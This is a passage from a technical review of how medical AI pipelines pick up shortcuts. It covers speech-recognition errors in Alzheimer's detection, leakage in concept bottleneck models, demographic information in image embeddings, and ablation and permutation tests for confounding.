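Accuracy stayed at 88%, but the errors changed eight people's predictions, seven of them towards Alzheimer's disease. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so it may be due to chance.

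The classifier had learned only from manual transcripts, so it could not have learned to use recognition errors. If the shift is real, the errors made some people's language look more like patients' language. Kang and colleagues found a likely reason. Controls named things in the picture, such as "cookie" and "sink", about twice as often as patients did, and removing these words from a transcript moved its embedding towards the patients' side. A recogniser that misses such words therefore makes any speaker seem more impaired.

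The recogniser got most of the picture words right, so accuracy did not fall. Among the 40 people whose prediction stayed the same, the error rate for picture words was 14.3%, and 60% of all errors were in very common words such as "the", which mattered less to the classifier.

The three extra patients detected are weak evidence that recognition errors help. Lowering the score needed for a diagnosis would also have flagged more patients and more controls, even without those errors. Kang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.88 for both kinds of transcript, but this equals the average of the share of patients detected and the share of controls cleared. They therefore probably calculated it from yes-or-no predictions. If so, it does not show whether the errors made the detector better at ranking patients above controls.

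### Thirty-six sets of transcripts

In *Beyond Manual Transcripts*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) transcribed the ADReSS recordings with 18 speech recognisers, each before and after fine-tuning on other recordings of the same kind. They then trained and tested detectors on each of the 36 resulting sets of transcripts, using three kinds of input, which gave the detectors a chance to learn from the recognisers' errors.

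| Input to the detector | Accuracy with manual transcripts | Accuracy with the best automatic set | Automatic sets that beat manual transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 language measures | 79.2% | 85.4% | 10 of 36 |
| BERT embeddings | 81.7% | 84.6% | 7 of 36 |
| Both | 80.4% | 82.5% | 4 of 36 |

Most automatic transcripts led to worse detection than manual ones with every kind of input. Detection accuracy did not closely follow the word error rate. With the 35 language measures, two sets of automatic transcripts reached 85.4% accuracy, although their error rates were 28.7% and 45.7%. Transcripts from the most accurate recogniser, which had an error rate of 26.4%, gave an accuracy of only 77.1%.

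The gain from 79.2% to 85.4% is 6.25 percentage points, or three of the 48 people in the test set. Liu and colleagues averaged ten training runs, which reduces chance variation from training but not from the small test set. An accuracy of about 80% measured on 48 people has a standard error of about 6 points. Choosing the best of 36 results on the same test set also favours results that are high by chance.

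More recent work suggests that better speech recognition improves dementia detection. Samanta (2026), in *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, compared two sizes of Whisper on 166 recordings from ADReSSo, a successor to ADReSS. With the same type of classifier, the average of the detection rates for patients and controls was 0.785 for the larger version and 0.735 for the smaller one. Samanta calls the difference highly significant, but the test treats 25 overlapping splits of the same people as independent, which exaggerates the certainty. *LSEAD* (2026) also obtained its best accuracy, 90.0%, with Whisper, and attributes this to Whisper's ability to cope with noise and varied speakers.

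These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. A better recogniser preserves more of the words that distinguish patients from controls, but a worse one may add clues through its errors. The best recogniser for detection would then depend on which effect is larger.

### Errors as signs of disease

Liu and colleagues think the errors help because they affect patients and controls differently. The automatic transcripts of patients' speech had fewer words, shorter sentences, and a higher share of fillers and repetitions than the manual ones. The researchers attribute this to indistinct pronunciation and broken speech, and suggest designing recognisers that strengthen the effect.

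This explanation fits the higher error rates that Braun and colleagues found in the PARLO recordings, where equipment and age differed little between groups. If it is correct, the errors reflect the disease. However, the experiment by Liu and colleagues did not test it. They compared the transcripts' features but published word error rates only as averages across patients and controls combined. Noisier recordings of patients could also have led to missing words and shorter sentences.

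### Errors as signs of the recording

ADReSS and ADReSSo both come from the Pitt corpus, the most widely used collection of English speech for Alzheimer's research. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) joined together the silent parts of each original Pitt recording and trained a network on the silence alone. The network identified the patients with 98.9% accuracy. On silence from a Chinese dataset, accuracy was 57.3%, close to chance.

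The researchers also trained a network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It predicted the participant's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy in the Pitt corpus and 64.1% in the Chinese data. The network may have used what the interviewers said or how they said it, but both speakers' audio contains the same background noise, which alone might explain the result.

The silence experiment does not directly explain the gains on ADReSS, whose creators had reduced the noise and evened out the volume. Detecting dementia from the silent parts of ADReSS recordings was only 56.7% accurate. However, noise reduction also alters speech. If patients' recordings were originally noisier, the processing may have distorted their voices more and caused more recognition errors, even though the silent parts no longer revealed the diagnosis.

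Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) show in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* that noise reduction can change predictions. They gave the Pitt recordings and transcripts to Kimi-Audio, a general model that accepts sound and text, without training it for the task. With the original sound, its F1 scores were 0.64 for patients and 0.67 for controls. With noise-reduced sound from the same people saying the same words, the scores were 0.72 and 0.23, because the model labelled far more people as patients.

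Sun and colleagues also trained their own audio models. Within the Pitt corpus, their main model did slightly better on noise-reduced recordings than on the originals, although background noise should have made the originals much easier to classify. This may be because they left the pretrained speech network unchanged, whereas Liu and colleagues retrained theirs, which let it adapt to the noise. The model trained on the original recordings did best on 56 recordings from a different collection, which would be surprising if it had relied mainly on the noise in the Pitt corpus.

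### Age, accent and the interviewer

Age is a clear confounder in the full Pitt corpus. People aged 75 or over made 38% of the patients' recordings and 8% of the controls', according to counts published by Sun and colleagues. Recognisers often make more errors with older speakers, so error rates could be a proxy for age. ADReSS reduces this problem by matching patients and controls on age and sex, but it does not match them on accent. Cohn and colleagues note that recognisers also do worse with less standard accents, so errors could reflect where people grew up if patients and controls came from different communities.

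In their 2025 study, Braun and colleagues predicted dementia on ADReSS with an accuracy of up to 0.73 using only age and a count of either the patient's or the interviewer's words. Since the groups have similar ages, the word counts probably account for most of that accuracy. Much of a detector's accuracy may therefore come from how much people say, and recognition errors that delete words directly lower the word count. A low count can be a sign of disease, but it can also reflect a brief interviewer or a participant who wanted to finish quickly.

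The interviewer's words can also enter the transcript. In Samanta's results, the words that most strongly indicated Alzheimer's disease included "going", "okay", "tell" and "picture", along with the word pairs "tell going" and "going picture". Samanta reads these as signs of vague speech, but they could also come from the interviewer. An instruction such as "tell me everything you see going on in this picture" becomes "tell going picture" after a program removes common words, as Samanta's did. The classifier may have relied on interviewers repeating the instructions to patients who had stopped talking, or on the recogniser picking up the interviewer more clearly than a quiet patient.

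Such prompting may result from the disease, but it also depends on the interviewer's habits and would disappear if an app gave the instructions. It cannot explain the gains that Liu and colleagues reported in 2025, because they removed the interviewers' speech before running the recognisers.

### A real signal can still be a shortcut

Even if the disease causes most of the extra errors, a detector that relies on them may stop working when the recogniser changes. Cohn and colleagues found a smaller gap in error rates between people with dementia and people without impairment when they used the larger of two Whisper models. Akinrintoyo and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on the speech of people with dementia and reduced its error rate for such speech from 39% to 24%. A similar update at a hospital would improve the transcripts, but a detector trained to associate errors with dementia might then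 miss more patients.

The errors would then be a shortcut, although they began as a sign of disease. Measuring pauses, loudness and clarity directly from the audio would be safer than using recognition errors as a proxy for them, provided the recording conditions were comparable.

### Data that could settle the question

The most useful dataset would contain patients and controls of similar age and background, recorded in the same rooms with the same equipment and instructions. Researchers would transcribe every recording by hand and with several speech recognisers, report the errors for each group, and train a detector on each set of transcripts. They would then test the detectors at a clinic that had supplied no training data. If detectors trained on automatic transcripts still did better than those trained on manual ones, differences in recording conditions would be unlikely to explain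 the result.

The PARLO corpus already has much of this, including manual transcripts and recordings from nine clinics. Braun and colleagues have so far tested classification only on its automatic transcripts, and the comparison with manual ones is missing. The recordings contain some remarks by examiners, which researchers would need to remove first.

Repeated recordings could separate the causes further. If researchers recorded the same person on the same day with two microphones or two interviewers, any difference in errors would come from the recording conditions. If they recorded people every year with the same equipment, accent would stay constant while the disease progressed. Errors that increased faster in patients than in controls of the same age would be strong evidence that the errors reflect the disease. Replacing the recogniser after training the detector would show whether that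 signal remains after a recogniser update.

The test set would also have to be much larger than 48 people. Suppose manual and automatic transcripts lead to different predictions for one person in six, as in the study by Kang and colleagues, and the true difference in accuracy is 6.25 percentage points. A study would then need about 330 test participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

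## What else do concept scores and embeddings carry, and is it used?

A transcript can carry traces of the microphone or the interviewer that nobody would notice by reading it. Concept scores and embeddings raise the same problem. Concept scores are a network's estimates of named findings, such as whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. Embeddings are long lists of unnamed numbers. Researchers can fairly easily measure what either one reveals about a patient's age, sex or hospital, but finding out whether a disease model uses that information takes a different kind of experiment.

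### Predicting named findings first

A concept bottleneck model estimates a set of findings, called concepts, and then predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A doctor can check the estimates, correct a wrong one and get a new prediction, which isn't possible with a network that goes straight from image to diagnosis.

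Let C be the true concepts, as labelled by experts, and Ĉ the upstream model's estimates of them. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two models:

- **Independent training.** The upstream model learns to predict C from the images, and the disease model learns to predict the diagnosis from C. The disease model receives Ĉ only once the system is in use.
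- **Sequential training.** Developers train the upstream model first, then train the disease model on its estimates, Ĉ.
- **Joint training.** Both models learn together by minimising λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the diagnosis). If λ is small, training can change the concept scores to improve the diagnosis, even if the concepts become less accurate.

The Parkinson's pipelines described earlier are sequential, since their developers finished the activity classifier before they trained the disease model.

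The estimates can be hard (yes or no) or graded, and graded scores can leak. Lockhart and colleagues also repeated a more extreme test with handwritten digits. The two concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4", and the data contained neither digit, so the right answer was always no. A second model could still tell odd digits from even ones with 67% accuracy using the graded scores, compared with 50% using the hard labels.

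### A definition and an example

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information about the diagnosis that the scores add once the true concepts are known:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,Ĉ).

H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis that remains when we know the concepts, and H(Y|C,Ĉ) is what remains when we also know the scores.

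Suppose 200 people have a chest X-ray, and the upstream model scores a single concept, a cloudy area in the lung. Pneumonia is present in 50 of the 100 people with a cloudy area and 10 of the 100 without one. The model gives a score of 0.1 to everyone without a cloudy area. It gives people with one a score of 0.9 if the image comes from a bedside scanner and 0.7 if it comes from the fixed machine. Among people with a cloudy area, staff used the bedside scanner for 40 of the 50 with pneumonia but only 10 of the 50 without it.

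Half of the people with a cloudy area have pneumonia, so the concept alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for this group. A score of 0.9 raises the probability of pneumonia to 80%, and a score of 0.7 lowers it to 20%. Either score leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the scores leak 0.28 bits. They leak nothing about the other 100 people, so the average leakage is 0.14 bits per person. Within the cloudy group, the AUROC rises from 0.5 with the hard concept to 0.8 with the graded score.

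Now suppose the score depends on the size of the cloudy area instead of the scanner, and the counts stay the same. The leakage now comes from the disease, but the formula still gives 0.14 bits, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

Rounding the scores at 0.5 removes the leak in this example, since 0.7 and 0.9 both become "yes". With a cutoff of 0.8, the upstream model would miss every cloudy area on the fixed machine, and this differential error in the concept would make its hard labels leak the same 0.14 bits.

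Researchers disagree on whether hard concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues say that they cannot, by definition, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which hard concepts did leak, though less than graded ones. Part of the disagreement is about training. The hard models of Parisini and colleagues use independent training, so their disease model learns from the experts' labels and cannot learn to use the upstream model's errors. A disease model trained on hard estimates could learn to use those errors.

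To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the diagnosis from C and another to predict it from C and Ĉ together, then take the difference between their average log losses. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as expected, but a few were negative, which true leakage cannot be. The estimates also depended on the type of classifier. Like the usable information of Xu and colleagues, they reflect what a particular model can extract.

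### How much leakage adds to accuracy

Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared the training methods on three tasks. The first was to identify handwritten digits from concepts such as thickness, length and slant. The second was to identify bird species from 45 visible features. The third was to predict whether patients in intensive care would recover or die, using six standard scores of organ failure, each divided into three levels of severity. The table gives the accuracy of the final prediction.

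| Task | Hard concepts | Graded, sequential | Graded, joint (λ = 0.1) | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 46.3% | 52.3% | 98.2% | almost 100% |
| Bird species | 56.1% | 65.2% | 72.3% | 84.4% |
| Survival in intensive care | 82.7% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 92.7% |

Thickness and slant are weak clues to which digit someone wrote, but the joint model identified digits almost perfectly because its concept scores had come to encode the digit. The scores' accuracy as measures of the concepts fell from 89.9% to 83.4%, a drop a developer might accept without suspecting the reason. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo raised λ from 0.1 to 100, digit accuracy fell to 56.1%.

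Leakage added only one percentage point in intensive care, although the concepts left out much of the information that the unrestricted network could use. This may be because the upstream model predicted the organ-failure levels with 98.7% accuracy. If most of its scores were close to 0 or 1, they could carry little other information. The effect of leakage therefore has to be measured for each pipeline, and the digit results are a poor guide to clinical pipelines.

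High concept accuracy does not show that a model relies only on the concepts. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on the same artificial data, with concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and final accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. They then replaced the estimated concepts with their true values, which should improve final accuracy or leave it unchanged. The first model did as well as a disease model trained on true concepts, but the second did 30 percentage points worse because it had relied on other information in the scores. According to Parisini and colleagues, failing this test shows that a model has leaked, but passing does not rule out leakage.

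### The dispute over leakage

Parisini and colleagues illustrate their concern with the example of a system that recommends cancer treatment from a tumour biopsy. Its concepts describe the tissue, for instance how aggressive the tumour looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The network may learn to encode information about the spread in its score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that score then also changes the information about the spread, and the recommendation shifts for reasons unrelated to the correction.

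Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that a list of concepts is almost never complete, and that a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate and few people will use it. He proposes to allow leakage but keep it separate from the concepts, so that correcting a concept changes only what it should. To encourage this, his training objective also penalises wrong final predictions made with the true concepts filled in.

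He tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model used independent training and had almost no leakage. The other received the 22 concept scores plus 500 numbers that the network could set without restriction.

| | Little leakage | 500 extra numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUROC for the concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The leaky model also improved when he corrected its concepts. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five inputs with the largest weights. Two training runs of the low-leakage model shared 4.5. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.0.

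These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct. They don't show that the leaked information is safe to use. One of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for "benign" leakage is that the extra numbers R keep everything the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).

If the hospital predicts the diagnosis in the training data and leaves a trace on the image, that trace is part of the right-hand side of the condition. Leakage can then meet the condition only if it includes the shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside because they affect every kind of neural network. He objects to treating leakage and shortcut learning as the same thing, which Makonnen and colleagues do when they call one an instance of the other.

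Leakage and shortcut learning are different problems. In the X-ray example, the same leak came from a scanner in one case and from the disease in the other. A pipeline can also take a shortcut without any leakage, if a correctly identified concept, such as a pacemaker, is more common among patients for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. For a clinical developer, though, a leak can carry a shortcut that is not labelled as any concept, so an argument that the leak is acceptable has to include some test of what it carries.

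### Reading age, sex and hospital from an embedding

The 500 extra numbers in that experiment amount to a small embedding. Many newer pipelines drop the named concepts and give the disease model only an embedding, usually from a large network trained on many images without diagnosis labels.

Researchers usually use probing to find out what concept scores and embeddings contain. For example, they leave the large network unchanged, collect its embeddings for patients of known sex, and train a simple model, such as a logistic regression, to predict sex from them. They then test this model, called the probe, on other patients. If it succeeds, the embeddings encode sex.

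Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, probed six pretrained networks. For the three chest X-ray networks, the probes predicted sex with an AUROC of at least 0.99 and explained 68% to 85% of the variation in age. For the three retinal photograph networks, the AUROC for sex was lower, between 0.61 and 0.73. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy for sex of 68% to 95%, depending on the network and dataset. The wrist-movement embeddings of Wang and colleagues fall at the top of this range.

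A negative result may only mean that the probe is too weak, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), nearest-neighbour probes identified race little better than chance, while a small neural network could identify it from the same embeddings. After Sharma removed age and sex from the retinal embeddings, linear probes fell to chance. For one network, however, a small neural probe still identified people aged 60 or over with an AUROC of about 0.72, the same as before the removal.

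The most striking results come from pathology, where laboratories stain tissue with slightly different procedures and scan it with different machines. Both differences affect the whole slide. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) probed ten networks using 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres. A logistic regression on the embeddings of one network, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

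They also compared the two influences directly. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, so its embeddings grouped images by centre more than by cancer. Virchow2 was the only network with an index above 1, at 1.2.

Newer networks and further training have improved robustness. Kömen and colleagues surveyed 20 networks and found robustness scores between 0.46 and 0.88, as summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports raising such scores to around 0.9. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* concludes that some recent networks represent biology more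 strongly than stain and scanner, but the best models in that study were still 6–10% less accurate on slides stained at several institutions.

### Why readable does not mean used

An embedding might contain two numbers, one for damage to the optic nerve and one for age. A probe, which is a separate model with its own weights, can read age from it perfectly. If the disease model gives the age number a weight of zero, its predictions do not depend on that number. The probe's success therefore shows only that the information was available.

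Whether the medical centre influences a prediction also depends on the type of disease model. De Jong and colleagues predicted cancer type by a vote among the most similar images. This method has no weights to adjust, so it cannot learn to ignore the centre. When it chose the wrong cancer type with Phikon-v2, the closest image of that wrong type came from the same centre as the image being classified in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. A logistic regression on the same embeddings could learn to give the centre less weight if doing so improved its fit to the training data.

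That reason comes from how the attribute relates to the diagnosis in the study. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) varied this relation using tissue slides from two hospitals at a time and six pretrained networks, which they left unchanged. Hospital and diagnosis were unrelated in the first training set. The researchers then strengthened the link in four steps, keeping the number of slides constant, until it was as strong as possible. In the test slides, hospital and diagnosis were always unrelated.

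Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, across the networks and across tasks involving skin, breast and lung cancer. Each slide's embeddings stayed the same throughout, and only the disease model's use of them changed. Averaged over all strengths of the link, balanced accuracy at distinguishing two types of breast cancer was 89% with the network CONCH and 67% with UNI-2, although this average also reflects how well each network does without any link. CONCH and another network, KEEP, encoded the hospital least, but this did not protect KEEP on every task. With the same method of combining image patches, KEEP had the lowest average of the six networks, 55%, at detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes.

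### Erasing an attribute from the embedding

Unlike Carretero and colleagues, an auditor with a finished study can't build new training sets, but can remove the attribute from the embeddings and retrain the disease model. To do this, Sharma calculated the average difference between the embeddings of women and men, and between those of people over and under 60. He removed these two directions from every embedding and measured how much the AUROC fell.

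It fell in all 12 combinations of network and disease. The largest losses, between 0.03 and 0.09, were for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, in a small dataset whose healthy participants were younger than its patients. How much age information a network encoded did not reliably predict the loss. In the glaucoma dataset, the probe explained 65% of the variation in age with the network RETFound and 34% with DINOv2, but the loss from erasing age and sex was 0.057 for RETFound and 0.090 for DINOv2. In a larger retinal dataset, DINOv2 had the smallest loss of the three networks.

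A drop in performance after erasure has two possible explanations. The disease model may have treated old-looking eyes as diseased, or glaucoma may change the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, so that erasing age also erased signs of disease. Sharma therefore repeated the test on patients paired with healthy people of similar age and, where the data allowed, the same sex. The drops almost disappeared, and he concludes that they came from demographic shortcuts.

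His artificial tests suggest some caution about the second explanation, because the matched test could miss a moderate biological overlap. He altered the retinal embeddings so that the disease really did resemble ageing. Erasure then reduced performance by 0.125 among all patients, but the matched test detected only 0.007 of that loss, because the disease model recovered most of the erased signal from other parts of the embedding.

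Sharma calls any use of age a "shortcut" if it stops helping once patients and controls have the same ages. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, so some of that use may be legitimate by the definition given at the start. However, there was reason to worry in the small glaucoma dataset, where Sharma compared the ten healthy eyes that had the highest disease scores with the ten that had the lowest. The high-scoring group was 15 years older, but an ophthalmologist's estimates of the hollow in the optic disc, which glaucoma enlarges, were similar in both groups.

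In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained 200 classifiers on chest X-ray embeddings. They found that erasing the demographic information a linear model could read reduced the differences in missed diagnoses between age groups, so some of those differences must have depended on the erased information.

### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, had already proposed a way to connect encoding to such gaps. Their method makes a network encode an attribute more or less strongly and checks whether the gap in performance changes with it. For age and fluid around the lungs, it works as follows:

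1. Train a network to detect the fluid in chest X-rays. The first part of the network produces features, and a final layer, or head, turns them into a prediction.
2. Measure how strongly the features encode age. Freeze them, train a linear probe to predict age, and record its average error. A network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years, and guessing the average age for everybody was off by 13.6, so the error should lie between these limits.
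3. Measure the performance gap. Among people who have the fluid, fit a curve for how the chance of detection changes with age. Do the same for false alarms among people who do not have it. The gap is the average steepness of the two curves. A value of 0.01 means that the odds of a positive result change by about 10% per decade of age.
4. Add a second head that predicts age from the same features, and train both heads together. Multiply the second head's influence on the features by a chosen number. A positive number makes the features encode more age, and a negative one makes them encode less.
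5. Repeat this with many different numbers. Brown and colleagues used 25, with five training runs each, which gave 125 networks.
6. Discard networks that detect the fluid poorly, then calculate the rank correlation between age encoding and the gap. If networks that encode more age consistently have larger gaps, the network is using age as a shortcut.

Unlike most of the literature, Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. This definition lets them study age, which may also be a legitimate clue.

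In the original X-ray data, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average three years older than those without. The researchers made a biased version by dropping mainly older people without the condition and younger people with it, and a balanced version in which the two groups had similar ages. The table also includes tests for an enlarged heart in X-rays of Black and White patients and for acne in photographs of skin. A positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with a larger gap.

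| Condition | Attribute | Average age difference | Correlation between encoding and gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 3 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid around the lungs, biased data | Age | 11 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, balanced data | Age | close to 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | not applicable | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
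| Acne | Age | 19 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The results on the three versions of the lung data are what we would expect if the method works. They are also the clearest evidence that how well a network's features encode an attribute is a poor measure of how much the network uses it. Brown and colleagues selected networks whose features predicted age about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe could not have distinguished those trained on balanced data from those trained on biased data. The average gap was 0.0016 for the networks trained on balanced data and 0.0384, or 24 times as large, for those trained on biased data.

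Reliance on age would not have been apparent from the AUROC either, which was 0.88 with the original data and 0.90 with the biased data, where age was more predictive. For enlarged heart, some of the altered networks were as accurate as the original and had smaller gaps between Black and White patients, so using race had brought no benefit that would justify it.

### A gap without a clear shortcut

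Acne showed the usual warning signs of an age shortcut: the patients were much younger than people with other skin conditions, the features encoded age, and the network was considerably less likely to detect acne in older people. The gap was between 0.058 and 0.076, larger than the average in the biased lung data. Yet making the network encode more or less information about age had no consistent effect on the gap. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be its main cause.

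They suggest other explanations. Acne may look different in older people, and the training data may have included too few older patients with acne. The diagnostic labels or the photographs may also have been worse for some ages. Removing age from the features would not help with any of these problems, but adding more pictures of older patients with acne might.

The evidence against a shortcut in the acne data is weaker than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The correlation was 0.18 for acne and 0.22 for the original lung data, where it counted as a shortcut. With roughly a hundred networks in each test, that difference could easily be due to chance. A rank correlation also measures how consistently the gap changes with the encoding, not how much it changes, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects shortcuts without measuring their strength. The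 acne result is therefore compatible with a small contribution from age, but it does not support the idea that age encoding explains most of a very large gap.

The method also requires that the second head change the encoding over a wide range and that every group be large enough to estimate the gap reliably. Forcing age out of the features can also damage signs of disease. In the original lung data, networks that encoded less age were slightly fairer but less accurate, so step 6 discards the worst of them.

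The hardest requirement for a pipeline is that developers can retrain the upstream network. A hospital that receives embeddings from an outside company's network cannot retrain it, and would have to rely on methods such as Sharma's, which change the embeddings after the network has produced them.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the tested model, without changing it, with two others. One predicts the same disease but is trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes, and the other predicts sex. The method divides the images into regions and ranks them by their importance to each model's predictions. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the sex classifier's than the balanced model's is, the tested model has probably used sex as a shortcut. The balanced model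 is needed because a disease and a person's sex can affect the same part of the body, so two models may rely on the same region for different reasons.

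## What can ablation and simple baselines show?

Developers who control their own pipeline can run an ablation, in which they change what one stage passes on and measure the effect on the disease model. Ablations often take little work, but most of their results have more than one explanation. A simple baseline, such as a model that receives only age and sex, takes even less work because it bypasses the pipeline.

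### Four ways to change a stage

In the earlier example, the walking detector reports 54 minutes a day for ordinary walkers and 36 for people who shuffle, although everyone walks for 60. Because shuffling is more common among the cases, the reported minutes predict the disease with an AUROC of 0.70.

The simplest ablation is to remove the walking minutes. If the disease model has no other useful input, its AUROC falls to 0.50. This shows that the minutes helped, but the same drop would occur if the disease really made people walk less, so it is evidence of a shortcut only if there is good reason to think that the disease does not affect walking time. If the AUROC hardly changes, another input, such as a step count from the same detector, may carry the same information.

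Replacing the detector's output with human labels is more informative. Annotators who watch a video of each person would record 60 minutes of walking for everyone, and a disease model retrained on their labels would have an AUROC of 0.50. The predictive information must then have come from the detector's errors. Those errors are a shortcut if the cases shuffled because of loose hospital slippers, but a mislabelled disease signal if the disease made them shuffle. Annotators should not know who is ill, because this could bias their labels. If the AUROC stayed at 0.70 with human labels, the detector's errors would not explain the model's performance, but walking time could still be a shortcut, for example because hospital patients have fewer places to go.

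Now suppose the detector passes on its average score, which is 0.95 for ordinary strides and 0.65 for shuffling ones. The AUROC is again 0.70. Replacing the scores with categories at a threshold of 0.5 labels every stride "walking", and the AUROC falls to 0.50. The disease model must have used score differences among strides in that category, which may reflect slippers, the severity of the disease or real uncertainty about what the person was doing. At a threshold of 0.8, every shuffling stride would be labelled "not walking" and the AUROC would stay at 0.70, so an unchanged AUROC does not rule out a shortcut.

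The last option is to swap the output at random among patients with the same value of a confounder. Suppose the study recorded footwear, and everyone in slippers shuffled when they walked. Researchers swap the minutes at random among the people in slippers, and separately among everyone else. Each person in slippers still has 36 minutes, so the AUROC stays at 0.70, and the minutes add no information about the disease beyond footwear. This points to a shortcut unless the disease influences people's choice of footwear. If the AUROC fell, the minutes would contain additional information, but it could come from another, unrecorded confounder.

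### Shuffling diagnoses in Parkinson's data

Researchers can shuffle the diagnoses instead of the output. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) did this in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, with 30-second smartphone recordings of people walking, some of whom had Parkinson's disease. The patients were usually older than the controls. The researchers sorted people into six groups by age and sex, shuffled the diagnoses within each group and retrained the models. This breaks the direct link between walking and diagnosis but keeps the link that runs through age and sex.

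With the true diagnoses, the AUROC was above 0.81. With shuffled diagnoses, it was still about 0.7, and the researchers estimated that the models would have reached only about 0.66 without information about age and sex. After shuffling, the AUROC was much lower with two broad age groups than with four, because people within a broad group still differ in age.

A year later, the same team found a flaw in this use of the method. In *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019), they show that for a linear model with standardised variables, the association that remains after shuffling is

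(effect of age on the feature × r) + (effect of disease on the feature × r²),

where r is the correlation between age and disease. Only the first term is due to age as a confounder. Suppose age has no effect on walking, the disease has an effect of 0.4, and r is 0.5. An association of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 remains after shuffling, a quarter of the total, although age contributed none of it. It remains because more of the old people are ill, so old people walk worse on average. The 0.7 in the phone data may therefore overstate the influence of age and sex. The slippers example avoids this problem because the disease has no effect on walking there.

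Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest checking the predictions directly, because if a model used only age, its predictions would be unrelated to the diagnosis among people of the same age. In the phone data, the predictions were related to the diagnosis after adjustment for age, and to age after adjustment for the diagnosis, so the model appears to have used information about both.

### Removing an input with and without retraining

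Developers can ablate an input by removing it only at test time, leaving the disease model unchanged, or by training a new model without it. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose the walking detector produces both minutes and steps, which carry the same information, and a Lasso regression gives all its weight to minutes. If the developers set everyone's minutes to the average at test time, the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.50. If they retrain without minutes, the new model uses steps and the AUROC stays at 0.70. Removal at test time measures how much the existing model depends on an input, while retraining tests whether the other inputs can replace it.

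Removing an input at test time can also exaggerate its importance, because the altered data are unlike anything in the model's training set. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in everyday photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed for the task.

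Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different model from the one under investigation. The new model may also rely on a substitute for whatever the researchers removed. For example, in *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), radiology reports predicted the findings on chest X-rays with an average AUROC of 0.979. Masking the names of the findings left the AUROC above 0.973, probably because a report can describe a finding's position, severity and treatment without naming it. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when a finding is rare, fell further, from 0.836 to as low as 0.750.

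Removing almost anything from an embedding can lower accuracy, so an ablation needs a control. Sharma erased age and sex from an early layer of a chest X-ray network and retrained the disease model on age-matched patients. The AUROC for an enlarged heart fell by 0.023. Erasing two directions calculated from randomly reassigned ages and sexes lowered it by 0.024, so the first drop isn't evidence that the model depended on age or sex.

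### What a metadata-only model can rule out

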